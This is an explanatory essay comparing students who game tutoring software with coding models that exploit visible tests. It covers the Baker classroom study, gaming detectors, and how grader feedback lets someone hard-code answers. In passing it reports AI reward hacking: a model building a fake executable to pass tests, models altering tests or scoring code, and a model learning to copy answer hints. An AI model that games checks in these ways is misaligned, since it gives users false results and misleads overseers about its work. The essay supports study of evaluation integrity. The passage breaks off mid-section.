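# Students Gaming Tutoring Systems as a Precedent for Coding Models Exploiting Visible Tests

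## Tutoring software, automatic graders and coding models

In education research, gaming the system means succeeding in educational software by exploiting its feedback and help instead of thinking about the material. A student who does not know an answer can type 1, then 2, then 3, until the software accepts one. Programming students can do something similar when an automatic grader, which runs tests on a student's program and reports a score, lets them submit repeatedly. Language models that write code now sometimes do something that looks similar, producing programs that pass the visible tests without doing what the user asked for.

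Education researchers were studying how students game tutoring software long before anyone studied how coding models exploit visible tests. They have observed students in classrooms, analyzed software logs and tested students afterwards to see what they had learned. It is uncertain whether their findings apply to models, because students have motives, such as getting a grade or finishing the lesson, while trained models have tendencies shaped by reward.

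### How a tutoring system works

An intelligent tutoring system sets a student problems and checks the work line by line. In *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, VanLehn describes such software as two loops: the outer loop picks the next task, and the inner loop runs once for each step the student takes in that task. A student solving 2.34x − 19.01 = 23.44 might enter 2.3x = 23.44 + 19.01, then 2.3x = 42.45, then x = 18.46. Each line is a step, and most tutors immediately mark each one right or wrong. Andes, a physics tutor, turns a correct step green and an incorrect one red.

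A student who gets stuck can ask for a hint. VanLehn gives a sequence from Andes about an elevator. The first hint points out that the elevator is slowing down. The next gives the rule that an object slowing down accelerates opposite to its velocity, and another applies the rule to the elevator. If the student keeps asking, the last hint is an instruction to draw the acceleration vector straight up. Researchers call this the bottom-out hint. Reaching it takes only a few clicks on a button labelled, for example, "Next", according to *Hint sequence*, an entry in the wiki of LearnLab, a learning-research centre.

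Tutoring systems give answers away because, as VanLehn notes, students who see only red marks and get no hints often guess repeatedly and then give up. Koedinger and Aleven (2021), in *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors*, describe how this works in the Cognitive Tutors, a family of systems common in American school mathematics. Every step ends with a correct response, either the student's own or one that the bottom-out hint supplies as an example. The software later sets another problem that needs the same skill, so the student has to show it without help.

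That second part depends on an estimate of what the student knows. The software divides a topic into small skills, each roughly what one step requires, and keeps setting problems until it infers that the student has mastered them all. In the usual calculation, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1995, p is the probability that the student knows a skill. After a correct first answer the new value is

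p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

where s is the chance that a student who knows the skill slips, and g the chance that one who does not guesses right. With p at 0.4, s at 0.1 and g at 0.2, a correct first answer raises the estimate to 0.75 and a wrong one lowers it to about 0.08. (A further small increase allows for learning from the step itself.)

Since only the first try counts, a student who guesses five times finishes the step but earns no credit for a right answer. This ought to make guessing pointless. It does not quite, as Baker, Corbett and colleagues, in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), pointed out. The tutor eventually runs out of fresh problems and sets old ones again, and teachers move slow students on so that they do not fall too far behind the class. A patient student can get to the next lesson without learning anything. (Ryan Baker, the lead author,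 studies education. Bowen Baker, an author of OpenAI work on reasoning models, is a different researcher.)

### Gaming, and how it differs from cheating

Students were gaming tutoring software long before the behaviour had that name. In *Gaming the System*, a retrospective on eight years of this research, Baker traces the first report to Tait, Hartley and Anderson in 1973, who studied lessons that a computer delivered by teletype. Researchers in the 1990s and early 2000s described it again, usually one behaviour at a time and under labels such as "hint abuse". Some people in the field called it "sleazing", a term coined by a high-school student that was too pejorative for most publications. Baker wanted a general term and held a contest, which Desney Tan won with "gaming the system".

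Two papers brought the term into print in 2004. The classroom study already mentioned linked gaming to poorer learning, and the other paper showed that a machine-learned model could detect gaming from students' actions in the software. Baker credits the new term with helping researchers see the same phenomenon in other kinds of learning software. Gaming was still hard to measure, because interfaces vary so much between lessons that equivalent behaviours can look quite different in the logs. Baker, Corbett and colleagues set out to overcome this difficulty in *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*.

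The classroom study gave two main examples. Systematic guessing is entering answers quickly and in sequence, or ticking every box in a multiple-choice list, until the software accepts one. Help abuse is requesting hints in quick succession until the software states the answer. Some writers use "help abuse" more broadly, for any request the student did not need, and counts of abuse depend heavily on such choices. LearnLab's *Help abuse* cites a geometry tutor where students abused hints on 36% of their actions, or 14% if a burst of rapid requests counts as one action. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) pointed out that some students who rush to the last hint may be looking for a worked example to study rather than gaming the system. Both groups click the same way, so only what a student does next can distinguish them.

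Baker and colleagues also distinguished gaming, which exploits loopholes in a system, from cheating, which directly violates its rules. In their example, preparation companies for the SAT, the American college admission test, teach students to use the structure of the questions to improve their guesses. People generally accept this, but they consider copying from a neighbour cheating. A student who types 1, 2, 3 into a tutor breaks no rule and only wastes a chance to learn.

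### Tests, graders and coding agents

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. An automatic grader runs a collection of these tests. In VanLehn's terms, a simple grader has no inner loop because it checks only the finished answer, not the steps towards it. A grader that lists every failed test provides some of the missing detail by showing the student which parts of the program to change.

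Visible tests are those whose results the student or model can see while working. Held-out tests check the same task, but their contents and results stay hidden until the work is finished. The gap is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests. A program that passes all ten visible tests and six of ten held-out ones has a gap of 40 percentage points. The crudest way to produce a gap is hard-coding, which means writing a program that returns stored answers for particular test inputs. For example, a hard-coded "sorting" program might recognise the list 3, 1, 2 and print 1, 2, 3, but be unable to sort any other list. Hard-coding is one form of test exploitation, which means passing visible tests without doing the task they are meant to check. A gap alone does not prove exploitation, because an honest programmer who forgot to handle empty lists can also produce one.

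A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs programs and reads the results in a loop. Developers train many such models by reinforcement learning. As Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained in Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), the model gets a problem and takes perhaps thousands of actions before it produces a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that one score becomes the training signal for every action. In coding, the score can come from unit tests. If the tests pass, training strengthens whatever the model did, including any step that faked a result. Researchers call the model being trained a policy, which means a rule for choosing actions. Training changes the policy's weights, its adjustable internal numbers. Test exploitation is one kind of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the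 reward's designer did not intend.

Whether this counts as cheating depends on the definition. In November 2025, NIST, the US government's standards institute, published an account of AI models cheating on evaluations. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even without an explicit rule or any finding about what the model understood. Much of what the 2004 study called gaming would therefore count. This broader definition suits NIST's purpose of checking whether a score measures what it should, because exploiting a loophole distorts the score whether or not anyone forbade it. However, it blurs the practical difference between exploiting a verdict and altering it. A student using a tutor can normally only exploit the verdict, whereas NIST cites cases in which models modified the tests or the scoring code.

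### Three kinds of hill-climbing

Hill-climbing means repeatedly changing a solution and keeping the changes that raise the score. People use the term for three different processes in AI, and a claim that is true of one may be false of the others.

In the first process, an agent revises its own work within a single session. It runs the tests, reads the failures, edits the program and tries again. In *SysAdmin* (2026), GPT-5 Mini could not compile the database program SQLite, so it read the test file and built a fake executable that gave the expected responses. The model's weights do not change during such a session. This process most resembles a student resubmitting to a grader.

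In an outer search, a separate program collects many candidate solutions, runs the tests on all of them and keeps the best, sometimes asking the model for variations on the winner. The model need not see any test results. Even without gaming, selection alone can make the winner's score on the visible tests misleadingly high. Suppose that a hundred candidates are equally mediocre, and each has an independent 60% chance of passing any given test. There is about a 99% chance that at least one will pass nine or more of ten visible tests, but that same candidate should pass only about six of ten held-out tests.

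Training is the third process and the only one that changes the model's weights, so behavior it reinforces can appear in later sessions on new tasks. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems that came with a hint containing the answer. The model learned to copy the hint and failed when they removed or replaced it. The closest equivalent in a student would be a habit that grows over a term of easy rewards. One coding product can combine all three processes, so a gap in its output does not show which one produced it.

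### Who has compared students with models

The comparison comes up fairly often, mostly in passing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, uses the example of a student to introduce behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A student rewarded for doing well on homework copies someone else's answers and learns nothing. The post also describes a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. The homework example is a slightly awkward fit, since copying is cheating by the 2004 distinction and the robot broke no rule.

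Sutskever's comparison in the 2025 interview concerns narrow preparation, not exploiting a grader. He imagined one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who does well after 100, and said that models resemble the first, "but even more". The first student really can solve contest problems, but the skill transfers poorly.

The closest parallel so far comes from a programming course. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) describes some students using coding agents to meet a required line count with filler, and likens this to specification gaming. The paper also distinguishes the two, because the students did the optimising, with a grade as their incentive, and the agent was a tool that made the literal requirement easy to reach. The evidence on students and the evidence on models come from separate literatures, and no study appears to have tested the comparison directly,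 for instance by giving both groups the same tasks with the same visible tests and measuring the gap in each.

### Five predictions from the student research

Findings about students can still be turned into claims that experiments on models could contradict.

1. Free, itemised feedback invites exploitation. A tutor that judges each step at no charge allows a student to search for the answer instead of working it out. Models should exploit tests more when they can run them without limit and see each result than when they get a single overall verdict.

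2. Scores rise without competence. In the 2004 classrooms, students who gamed often did worse on a later test than their prior knowledge would predict. The counterpart in models is a visible pass rate that climbs while the held-out rate stays behind. The student evidence is not unanimous: *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* (2022) applied an established detector to an algebra tutor and found no association between the gaming it detected and learning.

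3. Exploitation gathers where ability is lowest. All the heaviest gamers in 2004 had scored poorly on the pre-test, although many other low scorers never gamed at all. Models should then exploit tests most on tasks they cannot otherwise do, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) did find hacking increasing with difficulty for most of the models it examined. "Ability" has to mean ability relative to the task, though. NIST cites work with deliberately impossible coding tasks in which the more capable models generally cheated more.

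4. Task design matters more than the individual. Baker's group catalogued 79 ways in which tutor lessons can differ, and found a group of features that accounted for a considerable share of the variation in gaming. Motives and attitudes play a part as well, according to LearnLab's *Baker Choices in LE Space*, a project page. For models, the prediction is that changing the test environment should alter the rate of exploitation more than swapping one model for another.

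5. Restricting feedback helps but has costs. Designers have put delays between hints, deducted points for using them and removed the bottom-out hint altogether. Baker and colleagues considered the benefits unproven in 2004 and expected an arms race, with students finding new ways to game each redesign. They were also concerned about the majority who used help properly and would lose it. A coding agent that cannot see which tests failed has less to exploit, but it also has less to go on when it is trying to fix a real bug.

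## How students game a tutor and what it does to their learning

Suppose a step in a tutor lesson asks how many units each mark on a graph's axis should stand for, and the software accepts only 5. A student who does not want to work this out types 1, then 2, 3 and 4, and the software marks each one wrong. When the student types 5, the software marks it correct and opens the next step. In a few seconds, the student has found the answer for this graph without learning how to choose a scale for the next one.

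A classmate stuck on the same step uses the hints. The first hint might be to look at the largest value in the data. The student clicks through the hints without reading them until the last one, which is to enter 5. The student enters 5, and the software marks the step correct.

Both steps end up correct because the software compares the entry with the accepted answer and cannot check where the entry came from. Guessing takes even fewer tries on a menu with four options, where one first guess in four is correct. When the first response is not a correct answer, as with both students here, the log records that, and the software soon sets another problem that needs the same skill. The student can do the same thing again on that problem.

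### The 2004 classroom study

Ryan Baker's group set out to study off-task behaviour in general. Baker later recalled that adding gaming to the list of behaviours to watch for took very little extra effort. He still regrets that the paper's title calls gaming a kind of off-task behaviour.

Baker and colleagues observed 70 students aged about 12 to 14, in five classrooms at two suburban schools in the northeastern United States. The students spent two class periods on a tutor lesson about scatterplots. Before using the tutor, they watched a narrated slide presentation on the topic and then took the pre-test, so that any improvement on the post-test would reflect the tutor and not the slides. In each test they drew a scatterplot from a data set that also contained two irrelevant variables, and earned marks for each correct step. The two tests used nearly identical exercises, which half the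 students took in the reverse order.

Two observers recorded what the students did. An observer watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, using peripheral vision while appearing to look at someone else. They followed an order fixed before class, which kept dramatic behaviour from drawing extra attention. They recorded gaming only if the student made several rapid wrong entries or help requests within the 20 seconds. They made 563 observations, about eight per student.

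Students were gaming in 3% of the observations and chatting about other things in 11%. The observers saw 17 students (24%) gaming at least once. The tutor worked well overall, with the average score rising from 40% on the pre-test to 71% on the post-test.

| Measure | Correlation with post-test score |
|---|---|
| Gaming the system | −0.38 |
| General academic achievement | 0.36 |
| Pre-test score | 0.32 |
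| Talking about the work | −0.24 |
| Talking about other things | −0.19 (not significant) |
| Inactivity | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Other solitary off-task behaviour | −0.08 (not significant) |

How often students gamed the tutor predicted their post-test scores about as well as their prior knowledge did. This is hard to explain with the well-known time-on-task hypothesis, which holds that students learn less simply because they spend less time on the material. If lost time were the main problem, chatting should have harmed learning more than gaming did, since it took up more than three times as much of the lesson.

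The students who gamed most also started out knowing the least, so Baker and colleagues compared them with similar classmates. Eight students gamed in more than 10% of their observations, and none had scored above 17% on the pre-test. Another 24 students had equally low pre-test scores but never gamed. The two groups averaged 8% and 7% on the pre-test, but on the post-test the frequent gamers averaged 44% and the others 68%. With just eight students in one group, this large difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.10), meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this big about one time in ten.

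The measurement was also coarser than the percentages suggest. Three per cent of 563 observations is about 17, spread across 17 students, so the observers must have caught most of these students gaming only once. A student seen gaming once in eight observations has a rate of 12.5% and counts as a frequent gamer, while one seen gaming once in eleven has a rate of 9% and does not. Such noise usually weakens a correlation, which makes −0.38 rather impressive, but chance can also exaggerate a correlation in a sample this small.

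The post-test serves roughly the same purpose as a held-out test for a coding model. Gamed steps also end up correct, so the record of finished steps cannot distinguish the group that went on to score 44% from the group that scored 68%. However, the post-test measures what students can do after they leave the finished steps behind, whereas held-out tests measure the finished program and give little direct evidence of what the model that wrote it could have done.

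### Detecting gaming

Watching students one at a time is impractical for large numbers of them, and students behave differently in a laboratory. A colleague told Baker that when students gamed her tutor in the laboratory, she asked them to stop and they did. In the classrooms he observed, students typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away. Researchers have therefore tried to detect gaming from the logs that tutors keep during ordinary lessons, which record the time of every entry and help request.

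One way to detect gaming is for people to read excerpts of the logs and judge them. Richey, Zhang and colleagues, in *Gaming and confrustion explain learning advantages for a math digital learning game*, used this method on two versions of a course on decimals. One version was a learning game called Decimal Point, but playing it does not count as gaming the system, which students could do in either version. Two coders first went through some excerpts together to agree on criteria, then coded others separately. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.74 for excerpts in which students solved problems and 0.88 for those in which they picked an explanation from a list. The imperfect agreement between trained coders matters because human judgement is the standard for most automatic detectors.

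Experts can also write their judgement down as rules. The detector in *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* has 13, which its developers drew from a study of how experts decide whether a student is gaming. One rule matches a wrong answer followed by a similar wrong answer and then another similar answer, all in the same part of the problem. Two answers are similar if a few single-character changes turn one into the other. A run of 12, 13, 14 fits this pattern, but so might an honest student's attempts to fix an arithmetic slip. Anyone can read rules and apply them to new software without retraining, and in earlier comparisons this set carried over to other tutors better than a machine-learned detector did. However, the rules flagged 18% of actions in one algebra tutor, against 3.5% and 6.8% in earlier studies of other mathematics tutors, partly because of the kinds of task the algebra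 tutor set.

Baker and colleagues used machine learning to build a gaming detector. They described each student action by 26 basic features, such as how long it took and how many errors the student had previously made on that skill, and trained a model to match what classroom observers had seen. They scored it with A′, the probability that the detector correctly picks out the gaming student from a pair in which only one games, so chance is 0.5. The detector scored 0.85 at distinguishing students who gamed and learned poorly from students whom nobody had seen gaming. It scored 0.96 at distinguishing those same poor learners from students who gamed but did not learn poorly (the "GAMED-NOT-HURT" group).

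These scores fell when the detector was used in new settings. The table compares them with scores for the detectors that Richey and colleagues trained on their coded excerpts. It also includes the score for a detector that San Pedro, Baker and colleagues (2013) applied to ASSISTments, a free web-based mathematics tutor, in *Predicting College Enrollment from Student Interaction with an Intelligent Tutoring System*. Richey and colleagues reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is approximately the same measure as A′.

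| Detector | Tested on | A′ or AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, trained on 2003 classes | Same classes, same lesson | 0.85 |
| | 2004 classes, same lesson | 0.76 |
| Baker and colleagues, trained on 2004 classes | Same classes, same lesson | 0.92 |
| | 2004 classes, geometry lesson | 0.55 |
| San Pedro and colleagues | ASSISTments | 0.80 |
| Richey and colleagues, problem solving | Decimals course | 0.89 |
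| Richey and colleagues, explanation questions | Decimals course | 0.999 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Baker's group classified whole students and the others classified short stretches of work. The fall to 0.55 is still informative, because both lessons came from the same curriculum and the observers in the room noticed no substantial difference in how students gamed them. The detector had learned what gaming looks like in one interface but did no better than chance in the other.

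A detector can also have a good A′ and still raise many false alarms when gaming is rare. If 30 excerpts in 1,000 contain gaming, a detector that catches 80% of gaming and wrongly flags 10% of everything else will flag 24 of those 30 along with 97 others, so four flags in five are wrong. The ASSISTments detector had an A′ of 0.80 but a kappa of only 0.37. Such errors matter less for averages over thousands of students than for a decision about one child. Baker and colleagues expected a detector used in live lessons to stop working quickly if the tutor's response gave students a reason to learn how to fool it.

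### Whether gaming causes poorer learning

The students in the 2004 study chose for themselves whether to game the tutor, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. When Baker and colleagues controlled for the pre-test and general academic achievement, the correlation between gaming and the post-test only shrank from −0.38 to −0.34, so neither measure accounts for the association. But a pre-test measures what a student knows at the start, not how quickly the student learns. Some students may have begun guessing because the lesson was not working for them, in which case gaming was as much a result of poor learning as a cause of it.

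Baker and colleagues suggested two explanations. Students might game exactly the steps they find hardest, so that even a little gaming makes them miss the practice they need most. Or gaming might be a sign that a student cares more about performing than about learning, and so learns less on every step, including those done honestly. In the second case, a tutor that stopped the gaming might not improve learning at all. The researchers could not tell from their data which explanation was right. In an odd result that may be a clue, students who gamed more also talked more about the work with teachers and classmates (a correlation of 0.37), and this talk was also associated with lower post-test scores. Perhaps they were collecting answers from people as they did from the software, or perhaps teachers came over to help when they saw a student gaming.

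Confounding can also hide an association. In the first of three experiments with an algebra tutor, *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* found a correlation of −0.02 between detected gaming and learning gains. All students gamed more on questions with drop-down menus, and in one version of the tutor those questions came late in the course. Students with better pre-tests moved through the units faster, reached more of those questions, and so appeared to game more. The researchers corrected for this by predicting how much a student would normally game on each type of question, given their pre-test score and practice so far, and measuring how far the student departed from that prediction. The correction strengthened the correlation to −0.18 in the first experiment, and from −0.04 to −0.20 and −0.29 to −0.36 in the other two.

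This evidence is partly circular. The researchers judged their corrected measure partly by whether it was associated with poorer learning, and chose the corrections on the first data set with that in mind. Baker's group trained its detector to find harmful gaming, which is defined to include poor learning. A measure chosen this way may well be better, but it isn't independent evidence that gaming does harm. The improvement in the two later experiments is more persuasive because the researchers had settled the correction before applying it there.

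Research on when the harm occurs suggests how it might come about. *The impact of off-task and gaming behaviors on learning* (Cocea, Hershkovitz and Baker, 2009) distinguishes an immediate effect, in which a student learns less from the step at hand, from an aggregate one, in which lost time leaves fewer chances to practise. Gaming tended to have the immediate effect and off-task behaviour the aggregate one. This fits the episodes at the start of the section, since a student who chats for a minute returns to the same unsolved step, while one who guesses through it moves on without having worked it out.

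The decimals course comes closer to a test of cause and effect because the researchers assigned students to one of two versions. Richey and colleagues analysed 174 fifth- and sixth-grade students, of whom 81 played the game Decimal Point and 93 worked through the same problems on a plain background. The estimated probability of gaming during problem solving averaged 0.27 in the plain version and 0.14 in Decimal Point. Students in the plain version also did worse on a test immediately afterwards and on another a week later. Across both versions, with pre-test scores held constant, students who gamed one standard deviation more during problem solving scored 0.30 standard deviations lower on the immediate test and 0.42 lower on the delayed one. When the researchers controlled for gaming, they no longer detected a difference in test scores between the two versions.

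The learning game, Decimal Point, seems to have taught more because students gamed it less, but assigning students to different versions shows only that the version affected both gaming and test scores. Students also rated Decimal Point as more engaging, and greater engagement could have reduced gaming and improved learning separately. An experiment that changed only gaming would be stronger evidence, but it is hard to see how to run one on real students.

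In one of the longest follow-ups, San Pedro and colleagues used the logs of 3,747 New England students who had used ASSISTments in middle school from 2004 onwards, and checked which of them later enrolled in college. Those who did not enrol had gamed more on average (4.1% against 2.6%). When gaming was the only predictor, each additional standard deviation of it was associated with 27% lower odds of enrolling (an odds ratio of 0.731). When the researchers added eight other measures, including knowledge, boredom and carelessness, the odds ratio rose to 0.954 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.396), and they left gaming out of their final model.

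This result does not settle whether gaming affects college enrolment, because a regression cannot show why gaming and weak mathematics occur together. If weak mathematics leads students both to game and to skip college, controlling for knowledge correctly removes a spurious link. But if gaming is one of the reasons their mathematics is weak, the same adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for. In later work, *Long-Term Prediction from Topic-Level Knowledge and Engagement in Mathematics Learning* (Zambrano and Baker, 2024) reports that knowledge of the subject tends to be the most relevant predictor of college enrolment. For careers, however, *Predicting Student Participation in STEM* reports that gaming and carelessness in middle school do help to predict who goes on to work in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

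There is fairly good evidence, from several tutors, that students who game learn less in the short term. The evidence is weaker on how much of the difference gaming itself causes, and weakest on whether gaming has any lasting effect apart from its effect on what students know.

### Wrong estimates of what a student knows

Gaming also distorts the tutor's running estimate of each skill, and the error can go either way.

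The usual calculation, with the same figures as before, assumes a 10% chance of a slip and a 20% chance of a lucky guess. If a student whose estimated probability of knowing a skill is 0.9 gets impatient and clicks straight through to the answer, the software treats this as a wrong first response and lowers the estimate to about 0.53, although the student may have known the skill well. Another student does not know the skill, has an estimate of 0.4 and picks at random from four-option menus. Two lucky first picks in a row raise the estimate to 0.75 and then to 0.93, which will happen to about one such student in sixteen. The formula applies the same 20% chance of a lucky guess to everybody, so it doesn't account for a student who guesses every time.

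Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, a study first released in December 2025, tested how much damage gaming can do to models of student knowledge. Labelled examples of real gaming are scarce and expensive, so the researchers simulated it. They borrowed the idea of data poisoning from computer security, where an attacker plants misleading examples in the data that a model learns from. Their data were real logs from two mathematics tutors, one with 1,709 students and the other with 59. They set aside a fifth of the data as a test set and left it unaltered, then contaminated 5%, 25% or 50% of the rest in one of three ways:

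- To imitate random guessing, they changed correct answers to wrong ones and set the response time to one second.
- To imitate help abuse, they inserted three to five hint requests less than a second or so apart, often followed by an instant correct answer.
- To imitate systematic guessing, they generated a quick series of wrong answers that ended in a correct one.

They then trained three kinds of model on the contaminated data: the calculation above, known as Bayesian Knowledge Tracing; a logistic regression that accounts for how often a student has practised each skill; and a neural network that reads the whole sequence of answers. Each model predicted whether students in the test set would answer correctly and was again scored by AUC, here the probability that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.

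Random guessing did the most harm, cutting AUC by 15.2% on average, enough to take a model from 0.75 to about 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The largest drop was 28%, for logistic regression on the smaller data set with half the training data contaminated. Help abuse, which the researchers could simulate only in the tutor that offered hints, lowered AUC by 1.83% on average. Systematic guessing made almost no difference, and in a few conditions accuracy rose slightly. Liu and colleagues think the models treat this regular pattern as ordinary trial and error, partly because Bayesian Knowledge Tracing already allows for guesses and slips. They consider this as much a failure of detection as a sign of robustness, since the models fit the data well without detecting that nobody was learning.

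The design limits how far these figures apply to real classrooms. The simulated random guesser only turns right answers into wrong ones, never the reverse, so the simulation leaves out the inflated estimates that real guessing can produce. The one-second response times probably had no effect, because the models used only the student, the skill and whether the answer was correct. Contamination of half the data is also far more than anyone has observed; in the 2004 classrooms, students spent 3% of their time gaming. The supposedly clean logs came from real students, some of whom were certainly gaming already.

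Liu and colleagues measured how well the models predicted answers and left the estimates of mastery to future work. They expect a tutor to credit students who abuse hints with skills they lack and move them on to material that is too hard, while students who answer at random will get needless practice on easy problems. A tutor will make the first mistake if it counts answers copied from hints, but not if it gives credit only for correct first responses.

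Gaming can also harm students who never do it. A tutor's developers usually fit its model to data from all students together, so if many of them game, predictions get worse for everyone. One remedy is to estimate gaming and knowledge at the same time. The model in *Knowledge or Gaming?* measures gaming directly where a student made several attempts at a question. Where there was only one attempt, which might reflect knowledge or a lucky guess, it infers the likelihood of gaming from patterns across students' other responses. On two real datasets, the model described students' learning better than models that treated every answer as honest.

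## What a list of failed tests gives away, and how programming students use it

Suppose an assignment asks for a program that decides whether a loan application meets a bank's rules. The automatic grader runs ten tests, each with a different application and an expected answer of yes or no. A student who knows what the ten applications look like can ignore the rules and hard-code the answers. The student has to find the right set of ten answers among 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets.

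How long this takes depends on what the grader reports. If it reports only whether the whole program passed, each failure rules out a single set of answers. A student then needs up to 1,024 submissions, and about 512 on average.

If the grader reports how many tests passed, the student can use the score to correct the answers one at a time. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no answers, and the first submission answers no to everything and passes four tests. The second changes the first answer to yes. If the score rises to five, yes was right, and if it falls to three, the student changes the answer back. Checking each remaining answer takes one submission, so the student has full marks after at most 11 submissions.

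If the grader lists the tests that failed, a student can pass every test with two submissions. The first answers no to all of them, and the second changes the answer for each test on the list.

A student who types 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into a tutor until it accepts one is guessing the answer to a single question, and a programming student who is shown a list of failed tests can guess the same way on all ten tests at once.

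### Larger sets of tests

If there are k tests, each with v possible answers, there are v^k possible sets of answers. A student who sees only an overall verdict may have to try them all.

With k tests and v possible answers to each, a student who sees only how many tests passed can submit a starting set of answers and then work through the tests one at a time. Each test has v − 1 other answers to try, so this takes at most k(v − 1) + 1 submissions. If the student can see which tests failed, they can try a new answer on all of those tests in each submission. They then need at most v submissions, because no test needs more than v tries.

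| Tests (k) | Answers per test (v) | Overall verdict: v^k | Count of passes: k(v − 1) + 1 | List of failures: v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 11 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,048,576 | 31 | 4 |
| 100 | 2 | about 10³⁰ | 101 | 2 |
| 100 | 4 | about 10⁶⁰ | 301 | 4 |

The last column does not depend on the number of tests. If an instructor adds ninety tests to discourage hard-coding, then hard-coding becomes much harder for students who see only a verdict, but no harder for students who see the list of failed tests.

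All these figures assume that the program can tell the tests apart. This is easy if students can read the inputs. Otherwise it is much harder, although the program might still use a detectable feature such as input length. The figures also assume that the grader runs the same tests every time, reports the results exactly and does not penalize submissions.

The other important assumption is that each test has a short, known list of possible answers, because a student can't find a paragraph of text by trying every possibility. But many graders print the expected output beside the student's own when a test fails. The student can then copy the expected outputs into the program and pass on the second submission, however many answers were possible.

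Which answers count as possible also depends on what the student already knows. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) analyses a similar problem, in which someone repeatedly checks a classifier's accuracy on the same data. It suggests treating the number of classes as the number of roughly equally likely labels for each item that is hard to classify. Likewise, a question with 100 possible answers effectively has two for a student who has ruled out the other 98.

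The figure for counts is what the one-at-a-time method guarantees, but cleverer methods need fewer submissions. Finding the answers from a count of passes is the same puzzle as a version of the board game Mastermind in which the codebreaker learns only how many pegs are right. According to *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback* (2022), the best strategy needs a number of guesses proportional to k log v / log k, provided that the number of possible answers per test, v, is far smaller than the number of tests, k. With 1,000 yes-or-no tests, a count has 1,001 possible values, so it gives at most about 10 bits of information. The student needs 1,000 bits, one for each yes-or-no answer, so no strategy can guarantee success in fewer than about 100 submissions.

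### Repeated queries to held-out data

Machine-learning researchers face a version of this problem. They usually set aside some data, called the holdout set, build a model on the rest, and then use the holdout set to estimate how the model will do on new cases. This works well the first time, but if they adjust the model after seeing the result and check it again on the same holdout set, information about that set leaks into the model.

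Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how misleading a holdout score can be. They generated a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each, with 10,000 attributes per example. They labelled every example at random, so no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new data. They then picked attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined them, a common procedure that most people wouldn't call cheating. With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set. Each attribute had happened to match the holdout labels slightly better than chance, and combining the attributes added up these small advantages.

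The same paper bounds how much feedback can raise the chance of a misleading score. Suppose that chance is at most β for any program written without feedback. If the program's author has received b bits of feedback, the feedback could have taken at most 2^b different values, so the chance of a misleading score is at most 2^b × β.

Suppose a program is scored on 1,000 tests drawn at random from all the cases it might meet. If it was written without feedback from those tests, the chance that its score is more than 10 percentage points from its true success rate is at most about 4 in a billion. After 10 bits of feedback, the bound is still small, at about 4 in a million. After 28 bits, it exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees anything. Reporting the exact number of passes three times is enough to reach that point, and one full list of results, at up to 1,000 bits, goes far past it.

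Each repeated overall failure reveals much less than one bit. A student who fails 1,000 times and then passes has received 1,001 verdicts, but only the timing of the pass could have varied, and about 10 bits are enough to describe that. Dwork and colleagues used this idea to design checks that give the same uninformative reply almost every time, so that an analyst can consult the holdout set very often.

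These are limits on the worst case, and an honest programmer who receives 1,000 bits of feedback may simply fix 1,000 bugs. A deliberate attack shows how close to the worst case someone can get. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams submit predictions for data whose labels are secret. A public leaderboard shows scores on part of the data, and the organisers use the rest for the final ranking. The attack ignores the data altogether:

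1. Submit many sets of random yes-or-no labels.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50% on the leaderboard.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of those sets give.

Every set in the second step is right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. The gain grows with the square root of the ratio of submissions to labels. With 4,000 labels on the public leaderboard, a thousand random submissions should produce a score of about 61%. On the other 8,000 labels in Blum and Hardt's simulation, the final entry's expected score was still 50%, the same as guessing. This gap is similar to the one between visible and held-out tests, and overall scores were enough to produce it.

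Their remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so someone changing one answer at a time would learn almost nothing. Even after the researchers adapted the simulated attack to the new rule, it produced only a small bias.

Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 submissions by about 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality and found that these real competitors, unlike the attacker, had overfitted little. Among the top 50 entries, public scores were if anything slightly worse than final ones, which they attributed to chance. They suggest that people who use a leaderboard only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats the last are in effect applying the Ladder's rule to themselves. The amount of information in the feedback limits how much people can exploit it, but how close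 they get to that limit depends on what they are trying to do.

### Marmoset's rationed feedback

Some programming courses limit what students learn from the grader. *Experiences with Marmoset* (Spacco, Padua-Perez and colleagues, 2006) describes a system of this kind that the University of Maryland introduced in autumn 2004. Students get the public tests with the assignment, and the instructor withholds the secret tests until after the deadline. Unusually, Marmoset also has confidential "release tests", whose results students can see in part while they work.

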